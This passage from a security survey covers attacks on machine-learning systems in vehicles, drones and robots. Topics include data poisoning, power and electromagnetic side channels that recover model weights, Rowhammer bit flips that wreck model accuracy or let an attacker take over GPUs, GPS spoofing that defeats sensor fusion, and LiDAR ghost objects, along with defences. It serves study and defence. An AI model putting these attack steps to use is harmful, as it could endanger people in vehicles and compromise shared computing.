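If 1% of the examples are poisoned, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a reviewer who checks 300 has a 95% chance. This assumes that the reviewer recognizes a poisoned example on seeing it. Doing so would be fairly easy in Huang and colleagues' experiment with a real robot arm, where the poisoned demonstrations show the arm moving a cup that the instruction does not mention. It would be much harder with *Mirage*, because all of its labels are correct.

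Robust aggregation limits the influence of any single source. If nine cars report that traffic is moving at 50 km/h and a tenth falsely reports that it has stopped, the average drops to 45 but the median remains 50. The median fails once more than half the reports are false, which a Sybil attacker can arrange by inventing enough cars. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020) warns that an attacker could do this remotely and on a large scale. A map service therefore also needs to make false identities hard to create, for example by issuing one certificate per vehicle. Robust aggregation can also delay correct information, because the first report of a newly closed lane conflicts with all the earlier reports.

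In a staged update, the operator sends a new model or map to a few machines first, watches for problems and keeps the old version ready. This can catch a junction missing from the map or a model that has become less accurate overall. It is unlikely to catch a backdoor, because the trigger will probably not appear during the trial.

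## Information leakage and induced hardware faults

Signatures and provenance records can protect a model until the machine loads it into memory. After that, an attacker may be able to work out the model's weights by measuring the chip while it runs, or change them by disturbing the memory.

### Why a running model leaves a trace

A chip uses more power when more of its bits switch between 0 and 1. When it multiplies an input by a weight, the number of bits that switch depends on both values, so its power use does too. The changing currents also give off radio waves, which a probe near the chip can pick up.

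Timing and memory traffic mostly reveal the model's structure. A larger layer takes longer to run and fetches more weights from memory, so a recording of the whole calculation shows a series of blocks that correspond to the layers. Some chips save time by skipping multiplications by zero, which makes the running time depend on the input as well.

To recover the weights, the attacker uses the fact that a neural network adds up long series of products. After each multiplication, the chip stores a running total:

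*zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + wᵢxᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is an input and *wᵢ* is a secret weight. The attacker gives the model many known inputs and records the power use each time. Each recording is called a *trace*. For every possible value of the first weight, the attacker predicts how power use would vary across the inputs, then calculates how well the prediction correlates with the traces. The value with the highest correlation is probably the right one. The attacker uses it to work out the next total and weight, and continues layer by layer.

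Suppose a weight is either 3 or 5, and power use rises with the number of ones in the product's binary form.

| Input | Measured power | Ones in the product if the weight is 3 | Ones in the product if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3 | 3 |

The measurements have a correlation of 0.99 with the predictions for 3 and −0.08 with those for 5, so the weight is almost certainly 3. Real traces are much noisier because the rest of the chip is working at the same time. Averaging *n* traces reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, so a signal ten times weaker takes about a hundred times as many traces to detect.

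### Extraction from real chips

In 2019 an attack called CSI NN used electromagnetic emissions to recover the layers and weights of small neural networks on microcontrollers, the simple chips found in appliances. Later attacks targeted specialized AI hardware. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes one that recovered weights from the first two layers of a network on a highly parallel accelerator, but only for filters with a single input and output channel.

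BarraCUDA, published in 2025, targeted the graphics processor (GPU) in the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other embedded devices. Most large models run on GPUs. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attackers needed physical access, knowledge of the model's architecture and the ability to choose its inputs. They placed a probe near the GPU and recorded about 15 million traces over 10 days, from which they extracted weights and biases (constants that the model adds to its totals).

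*Kraken* (2026) reports electromagnetic leakage from a language model running on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop GPU, in the *far field*, beyond the chip's immediate surroundings. The result is a proof of concept for leakage at that range and falls well short of copying a language model.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) argue in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that such results do little to show whether an attacker could copy a complete, working model. Most earlier attacks recovered weights from toy models or from the first layers of larger ones. BarraCUDA's target had random rather than trained weights. Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an embedded device.

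### What it takes to copy a whole model

Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with perfect measurements to find out how hard it would be to copy a model in full. The simulated traces contained exactly what the chip would leak, with no noise. The models were image classifiers, and the attacker already knew their architecture.

| Model | Layers to recover | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Traces needed for an equally accurate copy |
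|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

Under the same ideal conditions, an attacker can recover the key of AES, a standard encryption method, with fewer than ten traces. A network's depth seems to affect the number of traces needed much more than its size does. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but needs over ten times as many traces. An attack on ResNet-18 failed even after processing 200,000 traces, which cost more than $5,000 in computing time.

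Part of the difficulty comes from rounding. The models store numbers in 16 bits, and between 8 and 16 this format can represent only steps of about 0.008. If the running total is 8 and the next product is 0.003, the stored total stays at 8. Many different weights would produce the same total, so the attacker cannot tell them apart from the traces. A classifier also discards information as it processes an input, so its deeper layers receive less varied inputs. The attacker needs variety to tell one weight from another, which is why realistic photographs worked better than random inputs.

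Rounding also helps the attacker because it often removes the effect of a slightly wrong weight. The attack did not recover every weight of the small classifier exactly, even with 150,000 traces, but the copy made with 5,000 traces was as accurate as the original.

When Qaiss and colleagues added noise at a level based on BarraCUDA's physical measurements, they needed more than ten million traces to recover the 864 weights of the first layer alone. Recording that many traces at BarraCUDA's speed would take about a week.

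### From a copied model to a physical attack

An attacker who recovered a model could treat a black-box system as a white box and calculate an adversarial patch directly from the model's weights. A partial copy can also help. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered, trained the remaining ones themselves, and used the resulting model to design small image changes that fooled the original. When they had recovered more layers, the changes transferred better and the training required less data.

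Those tests used stored images and noise-free extraction. To cause harm, an attacker would still have to recover the model from a real device, design a pattern that works outdoors, and get the resulting error past the machine's other sensors and its planner. None of the experiments covered all these steps. CSI NN and BarraCUDA stopped at the model's parameters, and Qaiss and colleagues stopped at misclassified images. If Qaiss and colleagues are right about earlier work, nobody had fully recovered a realistic model from a real device.

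Knowing a model's architecture, without its weights, might be enough for an attacker to choose a good substitute model for a transfer attack. The choice of substitute mattered in the tests of stop-sign stickers. The architecture is easier to recover than the weights, and companies often use published designs.

One advantage of extraction is that the attacker can do it long before the attack and on a different machine. Someone could buy one drone, measure it for weeks in a private workshop, and use the result against every drone that runs the same model.

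### Leaks from sensors and encrypted traffic

Side channels can also expose what a machine senses or what its user asks. A sensor's wiring emits radio waves as well as picking them up, and Xiao and colleagues cite attacks that used these emissions to recover fingerprints, iris patterns and keystrokes on a touchscreen. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to language models on local devices, to target the user's prompts and the model's replies. If the model runs in the cloud, encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the data packets. *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses the sequence of packet sizes and intervals to infer the topic of a prompt, even when the provider sends several pieces of text together. A robot that receives its plans from a cloud language model might similarly reveal what kind of task it is doing. This would reduce privacy and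 could also help an attacker decide when to act.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Fault injection changes the model instead of observing it. Flipping a single bit can change a weight from 0.5 to 32,768 if the weight is stored as a 16-bit floating-point number. This format has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. The digits are multiplied by a power of two, and the exponent bits store that power plus 15. The weight 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its exponent bits store 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11110, or 30, which makes the weight 2¹⁵.

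Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight stored as a 16-bit floating-point number can change it from 0.5 to 32,768, which is far larger than the other weights in its layer. Multiplying it by an input of 2 then gives a result above 65,504, the largest number the format can hold. This bit is 0 in any weight between −2 and 2, a range that covers most weights in a typical model. Flipping the last of the ten fraction bits would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005.

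### Rowhammer attacks on graphics processors

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in closely packed rows. Reading one row repeatedly can make charge leak from the rows beside it until some of their bits flip. This effect, called *Rowhammer*, allows a program to change data it has no permission to write. Researchers have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

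Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory. They found only eight bits they could flip in the parts of the memory they tested. However, a single flip in the top exponent bit of a model weight reduced average accuracy across five well-known image classifiers, each with 1,000 categories, from 71.26% to 0.08%, about the level of random guessing. Flips in the mantissa bits lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

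These figures come from the most damaging of 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour in total. Choosing from 50 attempts gives a smaller advantage than it seems, because eight were usually enough. The researchers found no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080, and none of the flips on the A6000 fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

It is fairly easy to notice when a model gets everything wrong, and a car could respond by stopping. An attacker needs more control to cause one particular error. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained that control by flipping bits in the tables that determine which program can access which part of the GPU's memory. Their program could then read and alter everything in that memory. This let them copy a language model's weights without collecting the millions of traces that a side channel requires. They also reduced accuracy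 from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single branch in the code that performs the GPU's calculations, without altering any weights.

The next table shows how quickly the attacks improved. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits so the hardware can correct a flipped bit.

| Attack | Cards | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Main effect | Works with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
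| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | 16 | Accuracy close to zero | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | A6000 | 45 | Theft of weights, control of the computer | No |
| GPUThor (2026) | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | About 73,000 to 378,000 | Crashes, control of the computer | Yes, on the A6000 |

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced so many bit flips that several sometimes fell within the same 16 bytes. Error correction can repair one flipped bit in such a group and detect two. With three, it may change the data to another wrong value and report nothing unusual. On an A6000 with error correction enabled, they caused about one unrepairable error an hour, each of which stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. They also gained full control of the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that this takeover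 works on all four cards, but the researchers could not enable error correction on the other three, which they had rented in the cloud.

The vulnerability depends on the memory chips. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the tested cards with GDDR6X or high-bandwidth memory, or on newer GDDR6 cards. Researchers studying two other attacks from 2026, GeForge and GDDRHammer, tested 25 GDDR6 cards and found most of them vulnerable, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*.

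### Physical possession or a shared processor

Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the processor that holds the model. The program needs no special permissions, but the need to run it makes the attack closer to malware than to a false signal. Other faults require physical access to the device. For instance, an attacker can disturb a chip's supply voltage or hold a source of electromagnetic pulses against the chip, as in the backdoor attack that such a disturbance triggers.

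Either attack is difficult to carry out on a car. Someone who can attach equipment to the car's computer could also tamper with the brakes, although a brief electrical disturbance would leave less evidence. Rowhammer is impractical if the car runs only software signed by its manufacturer, but it would become a concern if downloaded apps shared memory with the perception model. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA's 2025 advice to switch on error correction included its embedded Jetson line. The advice does not show that anyone has flipped bits on a Jetson, but researchers have done so in the low-power memory used in phones, so embedded devices are not immune in principle.

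For a drone, leakage is a greater concern than induced faults. Drones get lost, and an opponent who captures one can study it at length. Inducing a fault during flight would require equipment already on board.

These priorities reverse for a *cloud-controlled robot*. An attacker is unlikely to reach the data centre's hardware but can rent time on it, and some providers let several customers take turns on one GPU. The attacker's program must run on the same GPU as the robot's model, and the model's data must sit next to memory that the attacker controls. Even a crash could be serious, because the robot would have no controller until the machine recovered, unless the operator had a spare. Lin and colleagues cite an average of about 20 minutes to bring a cloud machine back after such an error.

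### Reducing leakage

*Masking* splits each secret value into random parts. Instead of multiplying an input by the weight *w*, the chip picks a new random number *r* each time and uses

*wx = rx + (w − r)x*

With masking, the chip processes the two parts of each value separately, so its power use at any one moment depends on a random number. This takes two multiplications instead of one, which roughly doubles the work of the most demanding part of the model, and the chip must also generate the random numbers. Steps that are not simple sums, such as replacing negative values with zero, take more computation because the chip must perform them without recombining the parts. Masking suits whole-number arithmetic better than floating-point, where rounding makes the parts add up imprecisely. An attacker can respond with a higher-order attack, which combines measurements from several moments. *Kraken*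 introduces attacks of this type on neural networks.

*Constant-time execution* makes the chip perform the same operations in the same order whatever the data are. This is slower because the chip can no longer take shortcuts. If half of a layer's inputs are zero, for example, a chip that can't skip them does twice as many multiplications. The slowdown may be acceptable in a braking system, which needs a predictable response time anyway. Constant timing does not hide power use, and the total time still gives some indication of the model's size.

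Extra noise makes extraction slower but not impossible. In Qaiss and colleagues' simulations, copying the small classifier took about 200,000 traces at one noise level and about 400,000 when the noise was twice as strong. When they doubled the noise again, even 800,000 traces were not enough.

*Tamper resistance* keeps the attacker's probe away from the chip. A manufacturer can seal the electronics, shield them with metal, or add a sensor that erases the weights if someone opens the case. These measures have little effect on computing speed or memory, but they trap heat, make repairs harder and add weight, which shortens a drone's flight time. A shield does not hide variations in the current drawn from the battery unless the designer filters the supply.

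### Preventing and detecting faults

Error-correcting memory has the best-documented overhead. On the A6000, it uses about 6% of the memory, and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the *GPUHammer* tests. It stops the attacks that flip isolated bits, so it is still worth using even though GPUThor can defeat it.

After the GPUThor disclosure in August 2026, NVIDIA recommended further layers of protection. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, summarizes them in a notice to its members. NVIDIA advises operators to combine error correction with an IOMMU, a hardware barrier that limits which parts of the main memory a GPU can reach, and to review who shares each GPU. It says that a properly configured barrier can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host computer. The experiments provide more support for the claim that the barrier limits takeovers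 than for the claim that it blocks them, since Lin and colleagues got past it on the A6000 using a triple-bit error that the hardware had miscorrected. However, they found only one such error, and the more common double-bit errors led to a takeover only with the barrier off.

Operators can also monitor corrected errors, because a sudden rise may indicate an attack. The error counter on these cards becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so operators have to react early. Giving each customer a separate section of memory or a whole GPU prevents one customer from flipping another's bits, but leaves less hardware to share.

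A *weight integrity check* compares the weights in memory with a fingerprint computed when they were known to be correct. Reading 1 gigabyte of weights at 100 gigabytes per second takes 10 milliseconds, so a check every second would use about 1% of the memory bandwidth. Between checks, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres, possibly with a corrupted model. More frequent checks shorten that distance but use proportionally more bandwidth. The check also has to cover the program code, because the code change in *GPUBreach* left every weight intact.

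The lasting remedy is memory that counts each row's activations and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Engineers have already specified this feature for newer types of computer memory, but owners cannot add it to existing graphics cards.

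## How a false input passes through fusion, tracking and planning

A sticker on a sign, a forged satellite signal and a flipped bit in memory can all produce a wrong detection or a wrong position in a self-driving car. Before that error affects the brakes or steering, the car combines it with other measurements, compares it with sensor data from moments earlier, and plans a response. Each of these steps can remove the error, but some can also make it larger.

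### How fusion weights its sensors

Suppose a car measures its sideways position in two ways, by satellite navigation (*x_G*) and by matching LiDAR scans to a stored map (*x_L*). Each measurement has a typical error, its standard deviation *σ*. The most accurate combination gives each one a weight proportional to 1/*σ*², the inverse of its variance:

*estimate = w x_G + (1 − w) x_L*, where *w = σ_L² / (σ_G² + σ_L²)*

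If the satellite error is 0.5 metres and the LiDAR error 0.1 metres, satellite navigation gets about 4% of the weight. A spoofer who shifts the satellite-derived position by 1 metre therefore moves the fused estimate by only 4 cm. But if rain or an outdated map raises the LiDAR error to 1 metre, satellite navigation gets 80% of the weight and the same false signal moves the estimate by 80 cm.

Cars usually apply this rule through a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and updates it with each new measurement. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, counted 18 papers on fused localization at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, and 14 of them used a Kalman filter. Motion sensors carry the estimate forward between measurements. A new position *z* then corrects it:

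*new estimate = old estimate + K (z − old estimate)*, where *K = P / (P + R)*

*P* is the variance of the old estimate, and *R* is the variance of the new measurement. The *Kalman gain*, *K*, has the same form as *w*, with the running estimate in place of the LiDAR reading. *P* stays small when LiDAR matches are good and can grow when they are poor.

The filter usually has an outlier test as well. A common version rejects a measurement if

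*(z − old estimate)² / (P + R) > 3.84*

which means that it differs from the estimate by more than about 1.96 √(*P* + *R*). The table applies both formulas to a satellite receiver with an error of 0.5 metres.

| Uncertainty of the running estimate | Weight of the satellite reading | Largest false shift that passes the test | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 4% | 1.0 m | 0.04 m |
| 0.5 m | 50% | 1.4 m | 0.69 m |
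| 1 m | 80% | 2.2 m | 1.75 m |

An uncertain filter helps the attacker twice, because it accepts larger lies and gives them more weight.

The filter may then reject a correct reading. After the false reading in the last row, its calculated uncertainty drops to about 0.45 metres because it treats that reading as a useful measurement. If the LiDAR then recovers its usual accuracy of 0.1 metres, it will report the true position, which is 1.75 metres from the filter's estimate. The outlier test allows a difference of only 0.9 metres, so the filter discards this reading.

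### The GPS takeover of 2020

Shen and colleagues discovered this effect, which they called a *take-over*, in the localization software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system already in use in Chinese robotaxis. The software combined data from GPS, LiDAR and motion sensors, and its normal error was about 5 cm.

Researchers took a four-minute recording of a real drive and searched each 10-second window for the false GPS positions that would cause the largest sideways error in the car's estimated position. On a local road, an error of about 0.9 metres would put the car off the pavement, and 2.4 metres would put it in the opposite lane. In 76% of the windows, even the best attack they found could not reach 0.9 metres. The first false position moved the estimate by 6 cm at most, and five LiDAR readings arrived to correct it before the next GPS reading.

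In 14% of the windows, the error grew exponentially to more than 2 metres, and the filter eventually rejected the LiDAR as an outlier. In an artificial recording with no sensor noise, the error never exceeded 7.6 cm, so the attack relied on ordinary noise and imperfect LiDAR matching. These failures were most strongly associated with high initial uncertainty in the filter and high LiDAR uncertainty during the attack.

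An attacker outside the car cannot see these uncertainties. The team's attack, FusionRipper, infers them from the way the car drives:

1. The attacker follows the car and shifts its GPS position sideways by a small, constant distance. The car steers to correct an error that does not exist, so it drifts the opposite way. Usually the drift is tiny.
2. If the car drifts unusually far, the filter is probably uncertain. The attacker then increases the false shift rapidly.

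On the original recording, the attack could drive the car off the road within two minutes from 98% of starting points. The constant shift alone succeeded from 14% of them, the growing shift alone from 10%, and random shifts from about 4%. Across six recordings, the success rate was at least 97% for leaving the road and 91% for entering the opposite lane.

These rates use the best settings for each recording, which a real attacker would not know in advance. When Shen and colleagues chose the settings using some recordings and tested them on another, the averages fell to 84% and 81%. However, five of the six recordings lacked the map that the LiDAR software needed, so the team substituted perfect LiDAR positions, which made the attack harder.

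Shen and colleagues tested their attack on recordings and in a simulator rather than on a real car, because of the cost and the legal restrictions on GPS spoofing. In the simulator, a car running the complete Apollo software hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. They assumed that the attacker could measure the victim's position to within a few centimetres from a moving vehicle. When they tripled the assumed measurement errors, the attack's success rate in making the car leave the road fell to 84%.

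The results apply to software that is now more than six years old. Apollo's was the only production-grade program of this kind the researchers could obtain, so they could not say whether other companies' cars were vulnerable. Three years later, no other attack was known to have defeated fused localization in highly automated cars, according to *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023).

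The attack pushes the car out of its lane, so one possible check is to compare the estimated position with the lane markings a camera detects. Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its camera. *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Shen, 2022) demonstrates a lane-detection defence on a full-size self-driving test chassis.

### When one sensor decides

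Other fused systems can depend too heavily on one sensor. Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment by Nashimoto and colleagues on systems that calculate a vehicle's tilt from a gyroscope, accelerometer and magnetometer. Falsifying one sensor alone changed the calculated tilt when that sensor dominated the calculation.

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when a machine acts on one faulty sensor without checking it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Neither crash involved an attack or a learned model.

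In both 737 MAX crashes, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a reading that was far too high. A flight-control program called MCAS responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing's redesigned version compares the two readings and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also activates only once for each high reading.

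Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor is wrong, so MCAS has to stay off when they disagree. That is acceptable because pilots can fly without it, but a driverless car cannot simply switch off its only source of position.

Adding more sensors of the same kind may not help against an attacker. Xiao and colleagues point out that interference sent through a cable can reach every sensor connected to it. But different models of motion sensor usually resonate at different frequencies, so a tone that disturbs one may not affect another.

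### Combining detections from a camera and a LiDAR

Averaging works for positions, but a car also has to decide whether an object exists at all. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, describe two common designs:

- *Early fusion* combines the raw or lightly processed data, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image, and then looks for objects. It requires precise calibration.
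- *Late fusion* lets each sensor's software find objects separately. It treats two detections as the same object if their boxes overlap enough in the image.

With late fusion, the designer must decide what to do when only one of two sensors reports an object. If the car brakes for any detection, a hiding attack has to deceive both sensors, but an appearing attack needs to deceive only one. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, the opposite is true. Real systems use confidence scores and more elaborate rules, but making one kind of attack harder can still make the other easier.

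An attacker can also use a real object to make a false detection more credible. In the *frustum attack* of Hallyburton and colleagues, the attacker needs to spoof only the LiDAR, placing false points along the camera's line of sight to a real car. The camera measures the car's direction well but its distance poorly, so the two sensors seem to agree on a car at the wrong distance.

### Precision, continuity and distance

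To find out which sensor errors can cause physical harm, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers from 2015 to 2025. For each attack, they drew a graph that traces the error from the sensor through the car's software to a result such as a collision, with the conditions it must meet at each step. Three properties of the error are especially important:

- *Precision* is how closely the attacker can control the error. Weather, lighting and poor knowledge of the target all reduce it.
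- *Continuity* is how reliably the error persists from frame to frame. Zhang and colleagues do not rate it as high if the attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames.
- *Distance* is how far from the victim the error appears. A false obstacle has to be close to the car's path to cause hard braking.

These requirements can conflict. A nearby car affects planning more than a distant one, but it is also harder to imitate or hide because it fills much of the camera image and returns a dense set of LiDAR points.

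The graphs are qualitative, so they show how an attack could cause harm but not how likely that is. Two specialists drew each graph independently and then resolved their differences. Fifteen researchers each reviewed a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every measure, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty. The study also excludes cars in which one model turns sensor data directly into driving commands.

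### How a distant ghost car can cause hard braking

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a ghost vehicle, a car that is not there but that a LiDAR reports because an attacker has spoofed it. The direct way to cause an emergency stop is to put the ghost vehicle immediately in front of the victim, but spoofing an object within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR is difficult.

The other way is to make a more distant ghost seem to be moving into the victim's path:

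1. The attacker creates the ghost at a medium distance and moves it slightly in each scan.
2. The tracker links the detections into one object and calculates its speed.
3. The prediction software extends that movement and finds that the ghost will soon cross the victim's path.
4. The planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

Suppose the ghost is in the middle of the next lane and moves 10 cm towards the victim's lane between scans taken a tenth of a second apart. The tracker calculates a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the ghost should reach the middle of the victim's lane in 3.5 seconds, so the attack can work without the ghost ever appearing directly in front of the car.

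Tracking also helps the attacker by filling gaps between detections, much as spatial memorization retains a sign once it has been detected. A ghost object that appears in most frames can therefore look continuous, but a hiding attack has to last until the tracker drops the real object.

The ghost object must still appear repeatedly and move smoothly. Zhang and colleagues consider this achievable with existing LiDAR spoofing techniques, but only if the LiDAR determines the fused result. If the camera contradicts the LiDAR, the ghost may never reach the tracker.

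### What experiments leave out

Fusion is a serious obstacle to attacks on a single sensor, yet researchers have rarely tested such attacks against it. Of the 59 object-detection and localization attacks that Zhang and colleagues examined, only 4 had been evaluated on a system with sensor fusion. The published success rates of the other 55 do not show whether they would work against a fused system.

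Many experiments also measure success in single frames. In one earlier study of attacks on trajectory prediction, maintaining the error for six frames was much harder than causing it once. A momentary error may produce a wrong label in a test without changing how a car drives.

Simplified test software can give misleading results too. Researchers often connect a published detector, tracker and predictor and treat the combination as a self-driving car. Production-style systems such as Apollo and Autoware choose between several algorithms depending on the traffic situation. Earlier attacks targeted a neural predictor that Apollo uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Elsewhere, Apollo relies mainly on the lanes to predict where a vehicle will go.

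Apollo also smooths an object's path before predicting its movement and may make no prediction for an object moving too slowly. This could block an attack that researchers had demonstrated physically. They placed objects around a parked car to distort its detected position. A prediction model then forecast that the car would move, which caused unnecessary braking. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would not make a prediction for a parked car, so the small position errors would not cause a large prediction error.

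Even an error that reaches the planner may cause no harm. If a car misses a stop sign at an empty junction, it breaks a traffic rule but hits nobody. A delay in detecting an obstacle matters only at certain speeds and distances. An attacker who relies on such errors has to create the right traffic situation or wait for one.

### Small errors that grow

Later stages can also turn a modest error into a serious one. Zhang and colleagues tested three examples on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, using published research models for detection, tracking and prediction.

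| Error introduced | Effect on the later stages |
|---|---|
| A nearby car labelled as a motorcycle for half a second | The tracker dropped the car's history, and the system stopped predicting its movement |
| LiDAR data delayed by one second | The fused detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead |
| The car's own position shifted by less than 1 metre | The system predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car |

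When a car is mislabeled as a motorcycle, the error grows because many trackers treat the two classes separately. The new label starts a new track, which has too little history to predict the car's motion. An attacker might therefore disrupt tracking just by changing the car's label, without hiding the car.

A delay is harmful because fusion combines data that should describe the same moment. If a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at 14 metres per second, LiDAR data that are one second old show the obstacle 14 metres farther away than it is. The camera shows it at its current distance, so the two detections may not match.

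These experiments show weaknesses in the software but do not demonstrate complete attacks, because the researchers put the errors directly into the data or the models' outputs instead of producing them with a sticker, laser or forged signal. The results also depend on the particular tracker, detector and predictor.

A false position can affect perception in another way. Xu, Han and colleagues, in *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, identify seven paths from a false reading to a vehicle's action. In one, a car uses its position to decide which part of the camera image contains the traffic light it should obey. If the position is wrong, the car may look at another light, even though the camera image is correct. Shen shows a car detecting a green light at the next intersection when its own light was red. In another case, the selected area contained no light, so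 the car stopped at a green light.

### Attacking two sensors at once

Fusion offers less protection if the attacker can give several sensors the same false information. Zhang and colleagues say researchers have barely explored coordinated attacks on cameras and LiDAR, or on satellite receivers and motion sensors.

The best-developed method uses a solid object. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite work by Zhu and colleagues on objects designed to interfere with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar at once. The attacker does not have to synchronize anything, because all three sensors detect the same object. However, the object's shape and material must work against every sensor, and the attacker cannot change them as the car approaches.

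An attacker who uses signals instead has to match them in time and place. Khan, Islam and Hasan simulated such an attack in April 2026, combining an infrared laser to deceive the camera with LiDAR spoofing to create a phantom object that both sensors would report. Their conclusion that the threat is practical goes beyond their evidence, because a digital simulation does not test whether someone could keep two beams aligned with a moving car. The simulation does support the narrower claim that a fusion program may accept a false object when its sensors agree.

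Attacking a satellite receiver and a motion sensor together could similarly defeat the comparison that normally exposes a false position. But this would be hard to do on a moving vehicle because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an acoustic attack on a motion sensor requires close range and precise alignment.

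## Hardening sensors and detecting false readings

Sensor fusion can correct a false reading only if enough of the other readings are right, so each sensor also needs its own protection. Manufacturers can make false signals harder to inject, and software can look for readings that don't fit the machine's movements. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen surveyed defences against out-of-band signals and found many proposals but few practical tests.

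### Blocking interference before digitization

The simplest protection is a transducer that does not respond to signals it does not need to measure. The iPhone 6 Plus resisted DolphinAttack's inaudible voice commands because Apple had designed it to suppress ultrasound.

Filters, better amplifiers and shielding weaken unwanted signals that get past or around the transducer. Engineers measure this weakening in decibels (dB), and every 20 dB divides a signal's amplitude by ten. Foo Kune and colleagues, who had injected false heartbeats into cardiac implants, also measured three defences against radio interference:

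- A filter that passes only slow signals weakened the interference in a Bluetooth headset by 40 dB, while ordinary audio still got through.
- A differential input weakened interference by up to 30 dB. It measures the voltage between two matched wires, so interference that affects both wires equally cancels out.
- Metal shielding weakened interference by 40 dB, even with large gaps in it.

An attacker can overcome 40 dB of protection by using 10,000 times as much transmitter power or by moving about 100 times closer, since a radio wave's amplitude is inversely proportional to distance. With the same transmitter, an attack that worked from 10 metres without the protection would work only from about 10 centimetres with it.

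A filter works only before the interference becomes a slow signal. This may explain why, in a later experiment on motion sensors, a filter that blocked everything above 10 Hz could not remove the false readings, although the sound causing them had a frequency of thousands of hertz.

Shielding has side effects too. Foam around a hard drive made it less sensitive to sound, but did little against lower frequencies and raised the drive's temperature by 10 °C, which can itself cause a failure. A light sensor can work inside a wire mesh that blocks radio waves, but solid magnetic shielding would keep the light out.

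### Sampling at times an attacker cannot predict

An attacker who exploits aliasing relies on the digitizer taking its measurements at regular intervals. The WALNUT researchers proposed two countermeasures for accelerometers.

*Randomized sampling* adds a small random delay before each measurement. The samples then fall at random points in the vibration's cycle, so the false values largely cancel when averaged. For a vibration of amplitude *A*, the average of *N* such samples has a typical error of *A* / √(2*N*), or about 7% of *A* for 100 samples. However, a drone whose control loop runs 400 times a second would need 40,000 samples a second to average 100 in each pass through the loop.

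*Out-of-phase sampling* takes two measurements half a vibration apart and averages them:

*½ [cos θ + cos(θ + π)] = 0*

If the sensor resonates at 5,000 Hz, the two measurements are 0.1 milliseconds apart. The drone's real movement hardly changes in that time, so the average preserves it. An attacker can use a slightly different frequency, but averaging still removes about 97% of the amplitude of a tone 2% away from resonance.

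A third method digitizes the same signal at several different rates. A real movement gives the same result at each rate, but a high-frequency tone gives different results. For example, a 2,003 Hz tone looks like 3 Hz at 1,000 samples a second and like 197 Hz at 1,100. The sensor can detect the attack without a second transducer, though it needs more digitizers.

None of these methods removes a steady offset that arises before digitization, because the offset is the same in every sample, no matter when the sample is taken. An amplifier that clips a vibration unevenly produces this kind of offset.

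### Dummy sensors and redundant sensors

A dummy sensor has the same wiring and circuits as the real one but does not respond to the quantity being measured. Its output should stay constant, so any change suggests interference. Xiao and colleagues describe a matched dummy circuit for detecting electromagnetic attacks. Software may also be able to subtract the interference from the real measurement. Foo Kune and colleagues used a similar method, measuring the surrounding radio noise with a separate antenna or conductor. A dummy will miss an attack that affects only the real sensor, such as one that acts on a moving part the dummy lacks.

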